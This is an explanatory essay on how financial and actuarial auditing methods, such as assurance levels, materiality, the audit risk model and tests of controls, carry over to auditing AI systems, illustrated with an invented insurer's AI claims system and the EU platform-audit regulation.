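# Auditing complex computational systems: what carries over from financial and actuarial practice, and what the auditor must understand

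## What an audit is and what changes when the object is a computation

An audit is an independent check of a stated claim against agreed criteria, and it ends in an opinion that other people can rely on. In a financial audit, a company's directors publish accounts, and an outside accountant examines them and gives an opinion on whether they are right in every respect that would matter to an investor. In Britain, the Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 required directors to give shareholders audited accounts. Accountants have since applied the method to greenhouse gas emissions, legal compliance and the workings of a company's own safeguards.

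The things that need checking are increasingly computations. An insurer runs a capital model to estimate how much money it must hold to survive a very bad year. A video site runs a recommender system, which picks what each user sees next. Firms of all kinds give letters and forms to a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce text. Outsiders rely on the results but can seldom check them. Accountants and actuaries have long experience of vouching for things their readers cannot check, and the question is how much of that experience applies to computations.

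### The parts of an audit

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international auditing standards, describes the general form of an audit in its framework for "assurance engagements", which include audits. The framework appears in the *Supplement to the Handbook of International Quality Control, Auditing, Review, Other Assurance* (2022) and remains in a later edition (IAASB, 2025).

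An audit needs an auditor, readers, and a responsible party who answers for the thing being examined. The responsible party may be one of the readers but not the only one, so a company that checks itself purely for its own benefit has not had an audit. The auditor must also be independent. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, sets two requirements for independence in *AS 1000*, its standard on the auditor's general duties. The auditor must be capable of impartial judgment, and a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would have to agree that the auditor is.

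The claim is the result of applying criteria to a subject. Applying accounting rules to a company's financial position produces financial statements, and applying a measurement protocol to its emissions produces a greenhouse gas statement. Usually the responsible party does the measuring and the auditor checks the result, but the IAASB also allows "direct" engagements, in which the auditor does both.

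An auditor needs criteria to check a claim against. The IAASB wants criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and its *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) applies the same five qualities to sustainability reports. Criteria are reliable if different auditors using them would reach reasonably consistent results. Vague expectations do not qualify, so nobody can audit the claim "our system treats customers fairly" until it is made more specific. Even a clearer term, such as "customer satisfaction", leaves a choice of measure. One firm might use the complaints it resolved and another might use repeat purchases, and the two measures could easily give conflicting results.

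A larger quantity of audit evidence does not make up for poor quality. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, evidence the auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and questioning the company's staff is never enough by itself. The auditor must weigh evidence that contradicts the claim as well as evidence that supports it. Under *AS 1000*, the auditor may give a clean opinion only with enough evidence, and must otherwise explain why the opinion is not clean or state that no opinion is possible.

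### An invented example

Suppose that a health insurer uses an AI system to decide 100,000 claims a year. The system reads the claim form and the doctor's letters, and it approves or refuses. The insurer's management makes two statements about this claims system, and wants an auditor's opinion on each:

- Claim A: at most 2% of decisions breach the policy terms.
- Claim B: fewer than 1 decision in 100,000 wrongly refuses urgent treatment.

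Management is the responsible party, and the readers are the policyholders and the insurance regulator. The policy terms are the criteria for Claim A. The criteria for Claim B need more work, since somebody has to decide which treatments are urgent and who judges whether a refusal was wrong.

The two claims look alike but allow very different numbers of bad decisions. Claim A allows 2,000 a year, while Claim B allows none if read as a count for the year, or an average of less than one a year if read as a long-run rate. If the system were exactly at the limit of Claim A, an auditor who drew 300 decisions at random would expect to find 6 breaches. At the limit of Claim B, the sample would contain, on average, 0.003 wrongful refusals of urgent treatment.

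### What is not an audit

Developers test a system to find and fix faults. They don't need to issue an opinion, because the results are for their own use. An outside firm can also run tests without performing an audit. In what accountants call an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the firm agree on the procedures beforehand, and the firm reports its findings without drawing a conclusion. An auditor, by contrast, decides what to examine and may have to investigate further when something unexpected turns up. A contract to run a fixed list of benchmark tests on a language model belongs with agreed-upon procedures engagements, even if the parties call it an audit.

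Certification is a decision that a product may carry a mark. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes the European Union's version for AI. The AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a signed declaration and a CE label before a high-risk system goes on the market. In some cases a "notified body", an organisation appointed by a member state, carries out the assessment. A certifier may well use an auditor's work, but the mark shows only whether the product passed, while an audit opinion addresses one particular claim and gives the grounds for it.

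Researchers who evaluate a system choose their own question and often their own standard, and they don't need a claim to check. Confusingly, such evaluations are also called audits. Social scientists use the term "audit study" when they send employers matched fictitious applications under different names and count the replies. Verma and colleagues likewise speak of an audit when they discuss the news organisation ProPublica, which found racial bias in COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending in the US justice system. Such work can uncover things that an auditor with a narrow brief would miss, but it does not establish whether a specific statement by the system's owner is correct.

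Another difference is only in terminology. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for a somewhat punitive check of a system's outcomes, usually after release, and "assurance" for a more constructive review that also covers how the system was built. In accounting, by contrast, the IAASB treats an audit as one kind of assurance, and the PCAOB has rules for an audit that examines only a process, the company's internal control over financial reporting. The accountants' usage seems better for computations, because an auditor restricted to outcomes cannot use a large part of the evidence.

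### Reasonable and limited assurance

Assurance is the confidence that an audit gives its readers, and it comes in two grades. The PCAOB describes one of them, reasonable assurance, as a high but not absolute level. The auditor reaches it by reducing audit risk, the chance of a wrong opinion, to a suitably low level, and then states a conclusion directly, for example that, in the auditor's opinion, at most 2% of decisions breached the policy terms.

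Limited assurance takes less work than reasonable assurance and leaves a higher risk of a wrong conclusion. The auditor states the conclusion negatively, saying that nothing came to their attention to suggest that more than 2% of decisions did so. This is weaker than it may sound, because an auditor who examines less will notice less. The IAASB lets limited assurance range from just above the level that raises readers' confidence by a "clearly more than inconsequential" amount to just below reasonable assurance. It also accepts that a wrong conclusion may sometimes harm readers so badly that only reasonable assurance would be meaningful to them, and Claim B looks like such a case.

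Two of the IAASB's restrictions matter a good deal for computations. First, criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so an auditor cannot make a vague claim auditable by offering less assurance. Second, an auditor who has accepted a reasonable-assurance engagement may not switch to limited assurance just because the evidence is impossible to get. If the insurer refuses to hand over its records halfway through, the auditor has to report that.

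Two grades may be too few for AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is an audit of a system within a fixed period, and the highest is continuous verification meant to withstand even deception.

### Two traditions

A financial auditor checks whether a company's statements are materially correct, meaning free of errors large enough to change a reader's decision. Auditors cannot retrace every transaction at a large company, so they came to rely on internal controls, the procedures and mechanisms an organisation uses to prevent, detect or correct its own errors. In the claims system, a control might be a rule that a nurse reviews every refusal where the doctor's letter mentions an emergency.

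The auditor can then gather evidence in two ways. A test of controls checks whether a control is well designed and whether people applied it. In this case, the auditor checks whether the nurse's review would catch a wrongful refusal if done properly, and whether a competent nurse with the authority to overturn the system's decisions carried it out all year. A substantive test checks the audited figure or behaviour directly. The auditor takes a set of decisions and compares each one with the policy terms, without relying on the nurse's review.

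One kind of test cannot simply replace the other. The PCAOB's *AS 2301*, the US standard on responses to risk, does not allow an auditor to conclude that a control works because substantive tests found no errors. In the example, if no emergency claim went wrong this year, the nurse's review might have been excellent, or there might have been nothing for the nurse to catch.

Actuaries, by contrast, estimate the cost of uncertain future events. An insurer that sells pensions today will pay them for decades, so there is no invoice to check its estimate of the total against. The actuary can only ask whether the estimate is reasonable, and the answer depends on a model. The International Actuarial Association's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2025), an educational paper and not a binding standard, defines a model as a representation of some aspect of the world that turns data,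 assumptions and parameters into outputs. Model validation, an independent examination of whether a model is sound and fit for its stated use, therefore has to cover the data, the assumptions and the calculation that uses them.

Financial and actuarial auditing overlap in practice because an insurer's accounts contain actuarial estimates. Under an appendix to AS 1105, a financial auditor who uses the work of a company's specialist should test the company's data and evaluate the specialist's assumptions and methods. So the financial auditor sometimes has to examine how a model works, or find someone who can.

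### What makes a computation complex

Complexity here refers to four properties that make a computation hard to audit, rather than to length or difficulty as such. A ledger with ten million entries is long, but an auditor with a computer can check the addition of every line, and PCAOB rules expressly allow testing all items when software can do the work.

The first is that nobody can list all the possible inputs. A claim form with 60 yes-or-no boxes can be filled in 2^60 ways, about 1.2 × 10^18, and a machine testing a million a second would need about 36,500 years to finish. Free text allows far more, since a vocabulary of only 1,000 words gives 10^600 possible strings of 200 words. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to list. The auditor can review every decision the claims system made last year and still know little about how it would treat a letter unlike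 any it has processed.

A trained system's behaviour is not written down as rules. An insurer's capital model may have hundreds of equations, but a person wrote each one, and another person can read it and disagree. A language model has numerical parameters, often billions of them, which a training process adjusted until the outputs were good. An auditor could inspect every parameter without finding a rule for when to refuse a claim. Verma and colleagues count this opacity among the main technical barriers to auditing AI.

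Outputs may also vary from one run to the next, because a language model commonly picks each next word by a weighted random draw. Capital models also use random draws, to simulate many possible years, but the insurer can store the starting point of the random sequence and repeat a run exactly. This is often impractical for a language model in commercial service. That weakens re-performance, in which the auditor repeats a procedure to see whether the result agrees, and which the PCAOB ranks as the strongest ordinary test of a control. If the claims system refuses a particular claim in one run out of ten, an auditor who runs it once has a 90% chance of seeing an approval. An auditor who runs it ten times has a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of seeing only approvals.

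The last property is frequent change. A ledger does not change after it closes at the end of the year. A capital model changes occasionally, and a well-run insurer formally approves each change first. The language model inside a claims system may change whenever its supplier updates it or an engineer rewords its instructions. This matters because an auditor of any process ordinarily gives a conclusion only about the period examined and, as the IAASB notes, not about whether the process will keep working the same way.

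The International Actuarial Association distinguishes AI models from traditional ones by their adaptive and autonomous features, but holds that AI models still fall under its definition of a model and that the general principles of model governance still apply. That is plausible for governance, meaning who is responsible for a model and who may challenge it. It is less obvious for the examination itself, in which actuaries usually read the assumptions and judge them one by one.

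### Controls or understanding

How closely an auditor can examine a computation depends on access. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the internals, such as code, parameters and intermediate computations. A test of controls depends mostly on access to the organisation's logs, documents and staff, which neither term covers. For example, an auditor could examine the nurse's reviews thoroughly without any access to the claims system. An auditor can also have white-box access and still not understand the computation, as in the example of the printout of parameters.

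Existing rules for financial audits partly favour testing controls. Under AS 2301, an auditor may generally choose whether to rely on controls but must test them wherever substantive tests alone cannot supply enough evidence, which the PCAOB notes can happen with estimates from complex models. In August 2026 the IAASB (2026) published draft revisions of three of its standards that would go further. *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), from Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, summarises them. The draft would remove the current requirement to do some substantive testing of every material class of transactions. Auditors could rely on tests of controls alone where the controls reduce the risk to an acceptably low level, provided that the inherent risk (the chance of a material error before any control acts) is not near the top of the scale and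 the auditor has not classed the risk as significant. The proposals are open for comment until December 15, 2026.

Claim A might fit that description if most breaches are small and the insurer corrects them on appeal. Claim B almost certainly does not, because a wrongful refusal of urgent treatment can kill someone, and the PCAOB expects direct tests for significant risks in any case. But direct tests of a few hundred decisions reveal almost nothing about an error this rare, and the nurse sees only refusals whose letters mention an emergency. The auditor would therefore like to examine how the system reaches its decisions. However, Verma and colleagues define auditability as a capacity for independent evaluation that a system can have even if it is not transparent or explainable, and on that view an auditor could sometimes do without understanding how the system works. When is it enough to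 check the controls around a computation, and when must the auditor understand the computation itself?

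## Fixing the claim, the materiality threshold and the amount of evidence

An auditor needs a claim precise enough to be proved false before choosing between testing controls and studying the computation. "Our claims system is safe" is too vague. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that every audit needs a measurable specification. They find that safety mostly lacks such a specification, because many researchers rely on recognising unsafe behaviour when they see it.

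### Writing a claim that can be wrong

Claim A in the invented example, that at most 2% of decisions breach the policy terms, is a good start. The insurer still has to specify the property, the threshold, the population of cases, the period, and the system's version and boundary.

The property is whatever the auditor checks in each case. Experienced assessors will sometimes disagree about whether a refusal breaches a policy, so the claim needs a rule for settling disagreements, perhaps two independent readings and a third where they differ. Otherwise one auditor may find a breach rate of 1.5% and another 2.5% only because they used different assessors.

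The verdict can also depend on which property the auditor chooses to test. ProPublica objected that COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending, had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, meaning that it wrongly flagged a larger share of those who did not reoffend. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same chance of reoffending in each racial group. Vadlamani and colleagues give an example in which one auditing tool confirmed both statements.

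A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose a program flags 75 of 100 people in one group and 25 of 100 in another, and that in both groups 60% of the flagged people and 20% of the others reoffend. A flag indicates the same risk of reoffending in both groups. But the program flagged 30 of the 50 people who did not reoffend in the first group, or 60%, and only 10 of 70 in the second, or 14%. Whether the claim "the program is fair" passes depends on which of these properties "fair" refers to.

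The threshold is the tolerable error rate, the highest rate at which the auditor would still accept the claim. It needs a unit, such as decisions or money, because errors in 2% of decisions can affect more or less than 2% of the money.

The population could be the 100,000 claims that customers filed, or every claim they might file. An auditor can draw a random sample only from the filed claims, because nobody has a list of all the possible ones. Someone also has to decide which unusual cases to include. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that an audit may cover only reasonable use of a system, which leaves open what is reasonable. Here the insurer would have to say whether claims with forged letters count.

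Period and version matter because an average can hide a period of poor performance. If one version of the system decides 90,000 claims and breaches the terms in 1% of them, and its replacement decides the last 10,000 and breaches the terms in 10%, the year's total is 1,900 breaches. Claim A is then true for the year, even though the version now in service has the higher breach rate.

The boundary settles which parts of the process the claim covers. Suppose that a quality team rechecks decisions before they go out. If the claim is about the language model alone, the team's work has no bearing on it. If it is about the decisions that customers receive, the team is an internal control, and the auditor may be able to take credit for it. Written out in full, Claim A might read:

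> Version 3 of the claims system, the only version in use, decided 100,000 health claims between 1 January and 31 December. After the quality team's checks and before any appeal, at most 2% of these decisions breached the terms of the customer's policy. Two independent assessors judge each decision, and a third decides if they disagree.

### Duties to act and duties to succeed

Claim A is about a result. If the insurer instead claimed that it takes reasonable steps to keep decisions within the policy terms, that claim would need a different audit. The European Commission makes the same distinction in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs the yearly audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of the largest online platforms and search engines. The Commission tells auditors to adapt their methods to whether a duty is one of means or one of results.

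The duty to publish transparency reports looks like a duty of results. An auditor can check whether the platform published them on time and in the right format, and whether the data are complete and accurate. By contrast, the duty to protect minors is worded as a duty to take appropriate and proportionate measures. The auditor must find out how minors use the service, whether the platform has tools for checking age, whether those tools work, and how the platform monitors them. The auditor must then judge what would be appropriate for that service.

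Whether a claim about measures is true does not depend on whether a child comes to harm that year. Some duties, however, cover both measures and results. The European Commission wants auditors to assess whether a platform's measures against the risks it creates for society are reasonable, proportionate and effective, partly by comparing the risks before and after. Assessing effectiveness requires looking at results, but there is no numerical threshold for them.

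An insurer that cannot prove Claim B may instead claim that it has reasonable safeguards against wrongly refusing urgent treatment. That claim can be honest and useful, but a patient may easily mistake it for a claim about how often such refusals happen, so the auditor has to make the difference clear in the opinion.

### How large an error matters

The PCAOB's *AS 2105*, for American accounts, takes its test of materiality from the Supreme Court. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly changing the overall picture.

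Financial auditors express the materiality threshold as a sum of money. Under *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard, the auditor sets a tolerable misstatement for each account, low enough to leave room for errors elsewhere. In one of the standard's examples, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items, finds overstatements of $3,000, and projects an overstatement of $60,000 for all 1,000. If the tolerable misstatement were $50,000, the account would fail.

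The method works because dollar amounts can be added, so an auditor can combine an error in the inventory with one in the pension fund and compare the total with a single limit. But under the PCAOB's *AS 2810 ARM Amendment*, auditors weigh uncorrected errors both individually and in combination, using qualitative as well as quantitative factors. A small fraud may matter more than a larger accidental error because it raises doubts about everything else the same people did.

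The harms caused by the claims system cannot be added up in this way. Suppose it wrongly refuses 2,000 physiotherapy sessions at $50 each and one operation at $200,000. The sessions are 2,000 times worse by count, but the operation is twice as bad by money. Neither measure captures much of the harm to a patient whose condition worsens during the wait, or to one whose employer learns of a diagnosis from a misdirected letter. Investors might ignore all of these harms, while a policyholder would care most about the kind that could happen to them.

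Setting a separate threshold for each kind of harm avoids the need for an exchange rate between harms, which is why the example has a Claim B as well as a Claim A. But then nobody can say when several moderate harms together become material. If the insurer comes in just under its limits for wrongful refusals, delays and leaked records, it passes on all three. The European Commission lets auditors express the threshold in qualitative or quantitative terms, and counts deviations "individually or aggregated", but gives no method for adding unlike harms. Under its rules, a negative conclusion on any one obligation makes the overall opinion negative. That seems sensible where each obligation protects something different, but it doesn't catch a platform that narrowly meets all of them.

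### Who supplies the benchmark

Someone has to choose the 2% threshold. Under the European regulation, the platform must give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on them. If the platform meets its own benchmarks but the auditor has remarks about them, the conclusion is "positive with comments".

In the memorandum attached to the version of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/* (2023) that it sent to the Council, the European Commission reported that auditing firms expected difficulty setting criteria without benchmarks from the platforms or third parties. They worried that results would not be comparable and that their independence might suffer. Some respondents suggested that third parties could set the criteria, possibly through formal standards.

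In the claims system, for example, an insurer whose own monitoring shows 4% breaches could propose a threshold of 5%. It would probably pass, and the audit would be cheaper. An auditor who does not rely on controls needs 149 error-free cases to show that the rate is at most 2%, but only 59 to show with the same confidence that it is at most 5%. The insurer could similarly make Claim B easier to pass by defining "urgent" narrowly enough to exclude most cancers.

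The regulation gives the auditor some protection, since the platform may not influence the choice of methods, and criteria "based on" the platform's benchmarks need not copy them. But it gives little help to an auditor who thinks a benchmark is far too lenient, because that objection is treated as a comment on a positive conclusion. For a claim like B, where the customers bear the harm, a regulator or standards body would be a better source for the threshold than the insurer.

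### The audit risk model

With the claim and the threshold fixed, the auditor has to decide how much evidence is enough. The audit risk model answers this by working backwards from the chance of error that the auditor is willing to accept:

AR = IR × CR × DR

AR is audit risk, the chance of giving a clean opinion on a claim that is materially false. IR is inherent risk, the chance of a material error before any control acts. CR is control risk, the chance that the controls fail to stop or correct such an error. DR is detection risk, the chance that the auditor's own tests then miss it. A wrong clean opinion requires all three failures, so AR is the product of IR, CR and DR. The auditor assesses inherent and control risk, which belong to the company, but can change only detection risk. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1101*, the higher the company's risks, the lower the detection risk has to be.

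For Claim A, suppose the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5%, sets inherent risk at 100% so as not to rely on the system's own quality, and finds that tests of the quality team's work justify a control risk of 40%. Detection risk can then be 0.05 / (1 × 0.40), or 12.5%. A sample of 103 decisions with no breach is enough, because a system that breaches the terms in 2% of cases would pass this test at most 12.5% of the time. If the auditor relies on no controls, detection risk must be 5%, and the sample grows to 149. The table shows how the required sample size varies with control risk.

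| Control risk | Detection risk allowed | Error-free decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 149 |
| 60% | 8.3% | 123 |
| 40% | 12.5% | 103 |
| 20% | 25% | 69 |
| 10% | 50% | 35 |

The PCAOB defines control risk as the chance that controls fail to prevent or detect errors that add up to the tolerable amount, not as the share of individual errors they miss. If the controls would prevent or detect errors totaling that amount about half the time, control risk is 50%.

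An appendix to the same standard splits detection risk into the risk that analytical procedures miss the error and the risk that detailed tests miss it. Comparing this year's refusal rate with last year's is one such analytical procedure. If control risk is 50% and analytical risk is 30%, the detailed tests are allowed a 33% chance of missing the error. If control risk is 10% and analytical risk is 30%, the product is already 3%, and the appendix indicates that detailed tests may be unnecessary. Favourable judgments of these two risks can therefore remove the need to examine any decision in detail, so the audit depends heavily on those judgments.

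### What the product leaves out

The PCAOB's appendix calls these risks independent, and critics have attacked this for decades. Richard Dusenbury, Jane Reimers and Stephen Wheeler explain in the Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000) that if two firms have identical controls but one is inherently riskier, its control risk is higher too, because the same controls must catch more misstatements.

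The effect can be large. Suppose the quality team corrects 60% of breaches, whatever the system does. If the system breaches the terms in 4% of its decisions, 1.6% remain, and Claim A is true. If it breaches them in 10%, 4% remain, and Claim A is false, even though the team corrected the same share. The product is valid if the auditor assesses control risk for the case in which the system really does make many errors, but not if the auditor bases control risk on the team alone.

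Auditors seem to know this, at least roughly. Messier and Austen (*Research Summary 2*, 2000) asked 124 senior auditors and managers to assess both risks in eight cases, and found that the two assessments rose and fell together. Dusenbury and colleagues found that auditors adjusted later assessments to earlier ones. Neither result shows that the auditors adjusted by the right amount.

A second objection is about what the 5% means. Imagine 1,000 audits like the one above. With inherent risk at 100%, all 1,000 systems have a material error before the controls act. The controls correct it in 600. Of the other 400, the auditor's tests catch 350 and miss 50. The auditor therefore issues 650 clean opinions, and 50 of them are wrong:

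0.05 / (0.05 + 0.60) = 7.7%

The model's 5% is the share of all audits that end in a wrong clean opinion. Someone who relies on a clean opinion needs to know the share of clean opinions that are wrong, which is 7.7%.

Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, argued this point using a formula that a Canadian study group had adopted. It divides the product of the risks by that product plus (1 − IR), the chance that no material error arose. In one of Leslie's examples, inherent risk is 75%, and the controls, the analytical review and the detailed tests have risks of 30%, 40% and 25%. The product is 2.25%, but the chance of a material error after a clean audit is 8.26%. That chance rises to 21% when inherent risk is 90%, and to 100% when inherent risk is 100%, because an auditor who is certain that an error exists can only conclude from a clean result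 that the tests missed it.

Kinney (1984), in *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework*, agreed with much of this but found gaps in Leslie's formula too. The formula does not count errors corrected by the controls as sound outcomes, although the 7.7% calculation does. It also assumes that sound accounts always pass, which matters for Claim A. A system with a breach rate of 1% satisfies the claim but would produce 103 error-free decisions in a row only about 36% of the time. If all 600 sound systems were like that, about 213 would get a clean opinion, and the share of clean opinions that are wrong would rise to 19%.

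The share can also be much smaller. Kinney noted that all of these formulas allow only two states, no error or an error of exactly the material size. If the unsound systems breached the terms in 4% of cases, the sample would miss them only 1.5% of the time, and if the sound systems had no breaches, the share would fall to about 1%. With the same plan and the same 5% target, the share can therefore be anywhere from 1% to 19%, depending on what the auditor believes about systems of this kind.

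Kinney still defended the simple formula as a planning guide because it includes the factors that matter and shows in which direction each should change the auditor's work. An auditor who strongly expects a material error would probably stop testing whether the claim is true and estimate the size of the error instead, so Leslie's worst cases should rarely arise. Kinney also knew of no evidence that auditors who ignored the formula did more thorough work. The PCAOB makes a similarly modest case for the model, warning that it is not a mathematical formula that includes every factor. This defence is sound for planning, but it rules out quoting the 5% to readers as the chance that a clean opinion is wrong.

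### Other ways to combine the evidence

According to *Audit Risk Modelling* (Woodhead, 1992), by the early 1990s the established approach in the United States and Britain was to multiply the risks, and in Canada it was to use the Bayesian formula. A fuller Bayesian method gives a probability to every possible error rate instead of to just two states. *The Bayesian Approach to Audit Evidence* (Derks, de Swart and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the case for this method with a sample of 99 purchase orders, all free of errors, and the claim that at most 3% of orders contain an error. The usual significance test yields a p-value of 1, which means that the sample contains no evidence against the claim but does not measure how strongly the sample supports it. The paper recommends the Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are if the claim is true with how probable they are if it is false.

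Suppose an auditor applies the method to Claim A and starts by treating every breach rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The claim starts with a probability of only 2%. After 103 error-free decisions, its probability is 88%, and the Bayes factor is about 350. An auditor who had started at even odds, with the same spread of rates on each side of the threshold, would end up more than 99% sure. The starting point still matters, but it is written down, so a reader can object to it. Derks and colleagues acknowledge that auditors seldom use Bayesian methods.

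Srivastava and Shafer proposed another alternative in 1992, and *The Belief-Function Approach to Aggregating Audit Evidence* (Srivastava, 1995) develops it further. In the theory of belief functions, evidence can support a claim to degree 0.6 and leave the remaining 0.4 uncommitted instead of assigning it to the claim's opposite. The plausibility of an error is one minus the support for the claim, so it is high whenever the auditor merely lacks evidence. According to *Audit Risk Formula with Mixed Evidence*, Srivastava and Shafer showed that each factor in the audit risk model can be read as such a plausibility.

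This solves the puzzle about an inherent risk of 100%. Before the audit there is no evidence either way, so a material error is fully plausible, but nobody is certain that there is one. The quality team's work supports Claim A to degree 0.6 and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. The 103 decisions support it to degree 0.875 and leave 0.125 uncommitted. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, combining them leaves 0.4 × 0.125, or 0.05, uncommitted. The familiar 5% is then the plausibility of a material error, not the proportion of clean opinions that are wrong.

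The theory can also handle evidence against the claim, which the simple product leaves out. Suppose a former employee's complaint gives support of 0.3 to the view that Claim A is false. The standard rule for combining evidence discards the weight on contradictory combinations, here 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285, and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The plausibility of an error rises from 5% to 0.05 / 0.715, or about 7%.

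Srivastava's main practical concern is evidence that bears on several things at once. An auditor who writes to a company's customers may get support of 0.9 for the claim that their debts exist and 0.9 for the claim that the amounts are right. Treating these as independent gives combined support of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but Srivastava argues for 0.9 because both come from the same letters. With AI, overstating support is probably more dangerous than understating it. If two tests of the claims system use the same language model to grade the decisions, an auditor who counts them as independent support for the same claim will be too confident.

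Belief functions describe an auditor's ignorance better than the simple product formula does, but a degree of support of 0.6 is hard to check against experience. A probability of 60% is easier to check, because events given that probability should happen about 60 times out of 100. The simple formula is good enough for planning the test of Claim A, provided that the auditor assesses its factors together and then evaluates the result with one of the fuller methods.

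### Risk figures for a system with no history

All of these methods need numbers for inherent risk and control risk. An insurer can price car insurance using decades of accident records, but an auditor may have only a few months of records for a claims system, and a new version of the system may make even those irrelevant. The PCAOB lets auditors assess control risk below the maximum only if they have evidence from tests of controls. For inherent risk, auditors rely on what they learn about the company and its accounts.

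Kinney doubted that anyone could assess inherent risk separately, even in an established business. An airport security worker, for example, can't say how many passengers would carry guns on board if there were no checks, because nobody has ever seen the airport operate without checks. Passengers also behave differently because they expect to be searched. Kinney preferred to assess jointly the risk that an error arises and gets past the controls, since people can observe that combined risk but not its separate parts.

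A computation is easier to study than an airport in one respect: the auditor can switch the controls off. The insurer can run last year's claims through the system without the quality team, and assessors can count the breaches. The auditor can also add known errors to the team's queue and see how many it catches. This gives separate evidence for each factor. But people still adapt to the controls. Engineers may tolerate more errors because they know that somebody checks the output, and doctors may learn which words in a letter bring a nurse's review. Also, once assessors have judged a few hundred decisions to measure inherent risk, they have already done much of the work of a direct test.

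The European regulation directs auditors to consider earlier audits of the same service, published audit reports on similar services, guidance from the authorities and any risk analysis by the platform. It also directs them to consider the setting, such as whether many users are minors or organised disinformation is common. These sources are useful for identifying what might go wrong, but they are a weak basis for a figure like 40%, since two systems that use the same language model can differ greatly in their instructions, data and users.

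For Claim A, the simplest approach is to give no credit and set both risks at 100%. This requires 46 more test cases than a control risk of 40% would, but running them may well be less trouble than justifying the 40%. This approach does not work for Claim B, because a slightly larger sample cannot make up for what the auditor does not know.

### The European definitions

The platform regulation takes over the vocabulary of financial auditing almost entirely, but not always its meaning.

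| Term | US standards for financial audits | Regulation 2024/436 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit risk | A wrong opinion when the accounts are materially misstated | A wrong opinion or conclusion about compliance |
| Inherent risk | Susceptibility to material misstatement before any controls | Risk of non-compliance that comes from the service, its use and context, or the duty itself |
| Control risk | Controls fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time | Controls fail to prevent, detect and correct a misstatement in time |
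| Detection risk | The auditor's procedures miss a material misstatement | The auditor misses a misstatement relevant to compliance |
| Materiality | Would matter to a reasonable investor | Would reasonably affect the audit findings, conclusions and opinions |

Reasonable assurance means the same under the regulation as in financial auditing, and the regulation's wording matches the International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 200*. The regulation requires at least this level of assurance, and an auditor who cannot reach it on some obligation has to explain why in the report.

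The European definition of audit risk covers both a negative conclusion about a platform that complies and a positive conclusion about one that breaks the rules. The usual product of inherent, control and detection risk measures only the second. An auditor who requires an error-free sample could therefore keep that product at 5% and still fail many platforms that comply.

The other definitions are not quite consistent. Inherent risk is about non-compliance, while control and detection risk are about a "misstatement", which the regulation defines as an omission, misrepresentation or error in what the platform tells or shows the auditor. If a platform breaks a rule and openly admits it, there is non-compliance but no misstatement. The three risks therefore do not describe successive stages of one error, as they do in AR = IR × CR × DR, and multiplying them would make little sense. An auditor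 can fix this by treating the platform's declaration that it complies as the statement under audit, because every breach then makes that declaration false. The European Commission does not require the auditor to multiply the risks, only to analyse them in writing for each obligation before any testing and to update the analysis as evidence comes in.

In a financial audit, a misstatement is material if it could change an investor's decision. Under the regulation, materiality depends instead on the auditor's own conclusions, which is close to circular because the auditor needs the threshold to reach them. Defining materiality by what would change the mind of a regulator or an affected user would again tie the threshold to the audit's readers.

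The regulation is more specific about algorithms. The Commission warns that personalisation and frequent updates call for tests designed to keep detection risk low. For applications built on large language models, the auditor should first assess the platform's controls and then choose tests based on their strength, including tests in simulated environments. The definition of a misstatement also covers errors in the testing environment that the platform provides. For example, a test copy of a recommender system that behaves better than the real one is a misstatement, even if the difference is unintentional.

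## Testing the controls around the system

After deciding which claim to test and how much evidence is needed, an auditor usually tests the controls first, because good controls reduce the direct testing that remains. The most complete rules for this work are in the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's internal control over financial reporting. The standard covers errors in accounts, so an auditor applying it to the claims system needs to read "misstatement" as "wrong decision".

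Under AS 2201, the auditor should judge controls against the same recognised framework that management uses. Many American companies use COSO's, which comes from a committee of five accounting and finance associations. It divides internal control into five components. The control environment is the attitude and authority of the people in charge. Risk assessment identifies what could go wrong, and control activities are the checks themselves. Information and communication gets the facts to the people who need them, and monitoring shows whether the other components still work. At the insurer, the nurses' review of refusals is a control activity, and a monthly report to the board on how many refusals they overturned is monitoring.

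The framework doesn't depend on what kind of machine makes the decisions, so it carries over easily but gives little help in deciding whether a particular check would catch a language model's mistakes.

### Mapping the process and choosing controls

The auditor has to find the points where a material error could arise. The PCAOB considers a walkthrough often the most effective way to find them. In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the final record, using the same documents and software as the staff, and asks people at each important step what the procedures require of them. Here the auditor might follow one refused claim from the scanned doctor's letter to the refusal the customer received, and ask the staff along the way how they handle other kinds of claim.

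A walkthrough of the claims system would turn up several weak points. The scanner may lose a page, the system may misread the letter, an engineer may reword the system's instructions badly, or the supplier may replace the language model. But although the auditor can see the letter go in and the refusal come out, they can't trace the decision in between the way they could trace an invoice through a bookkeeping program.

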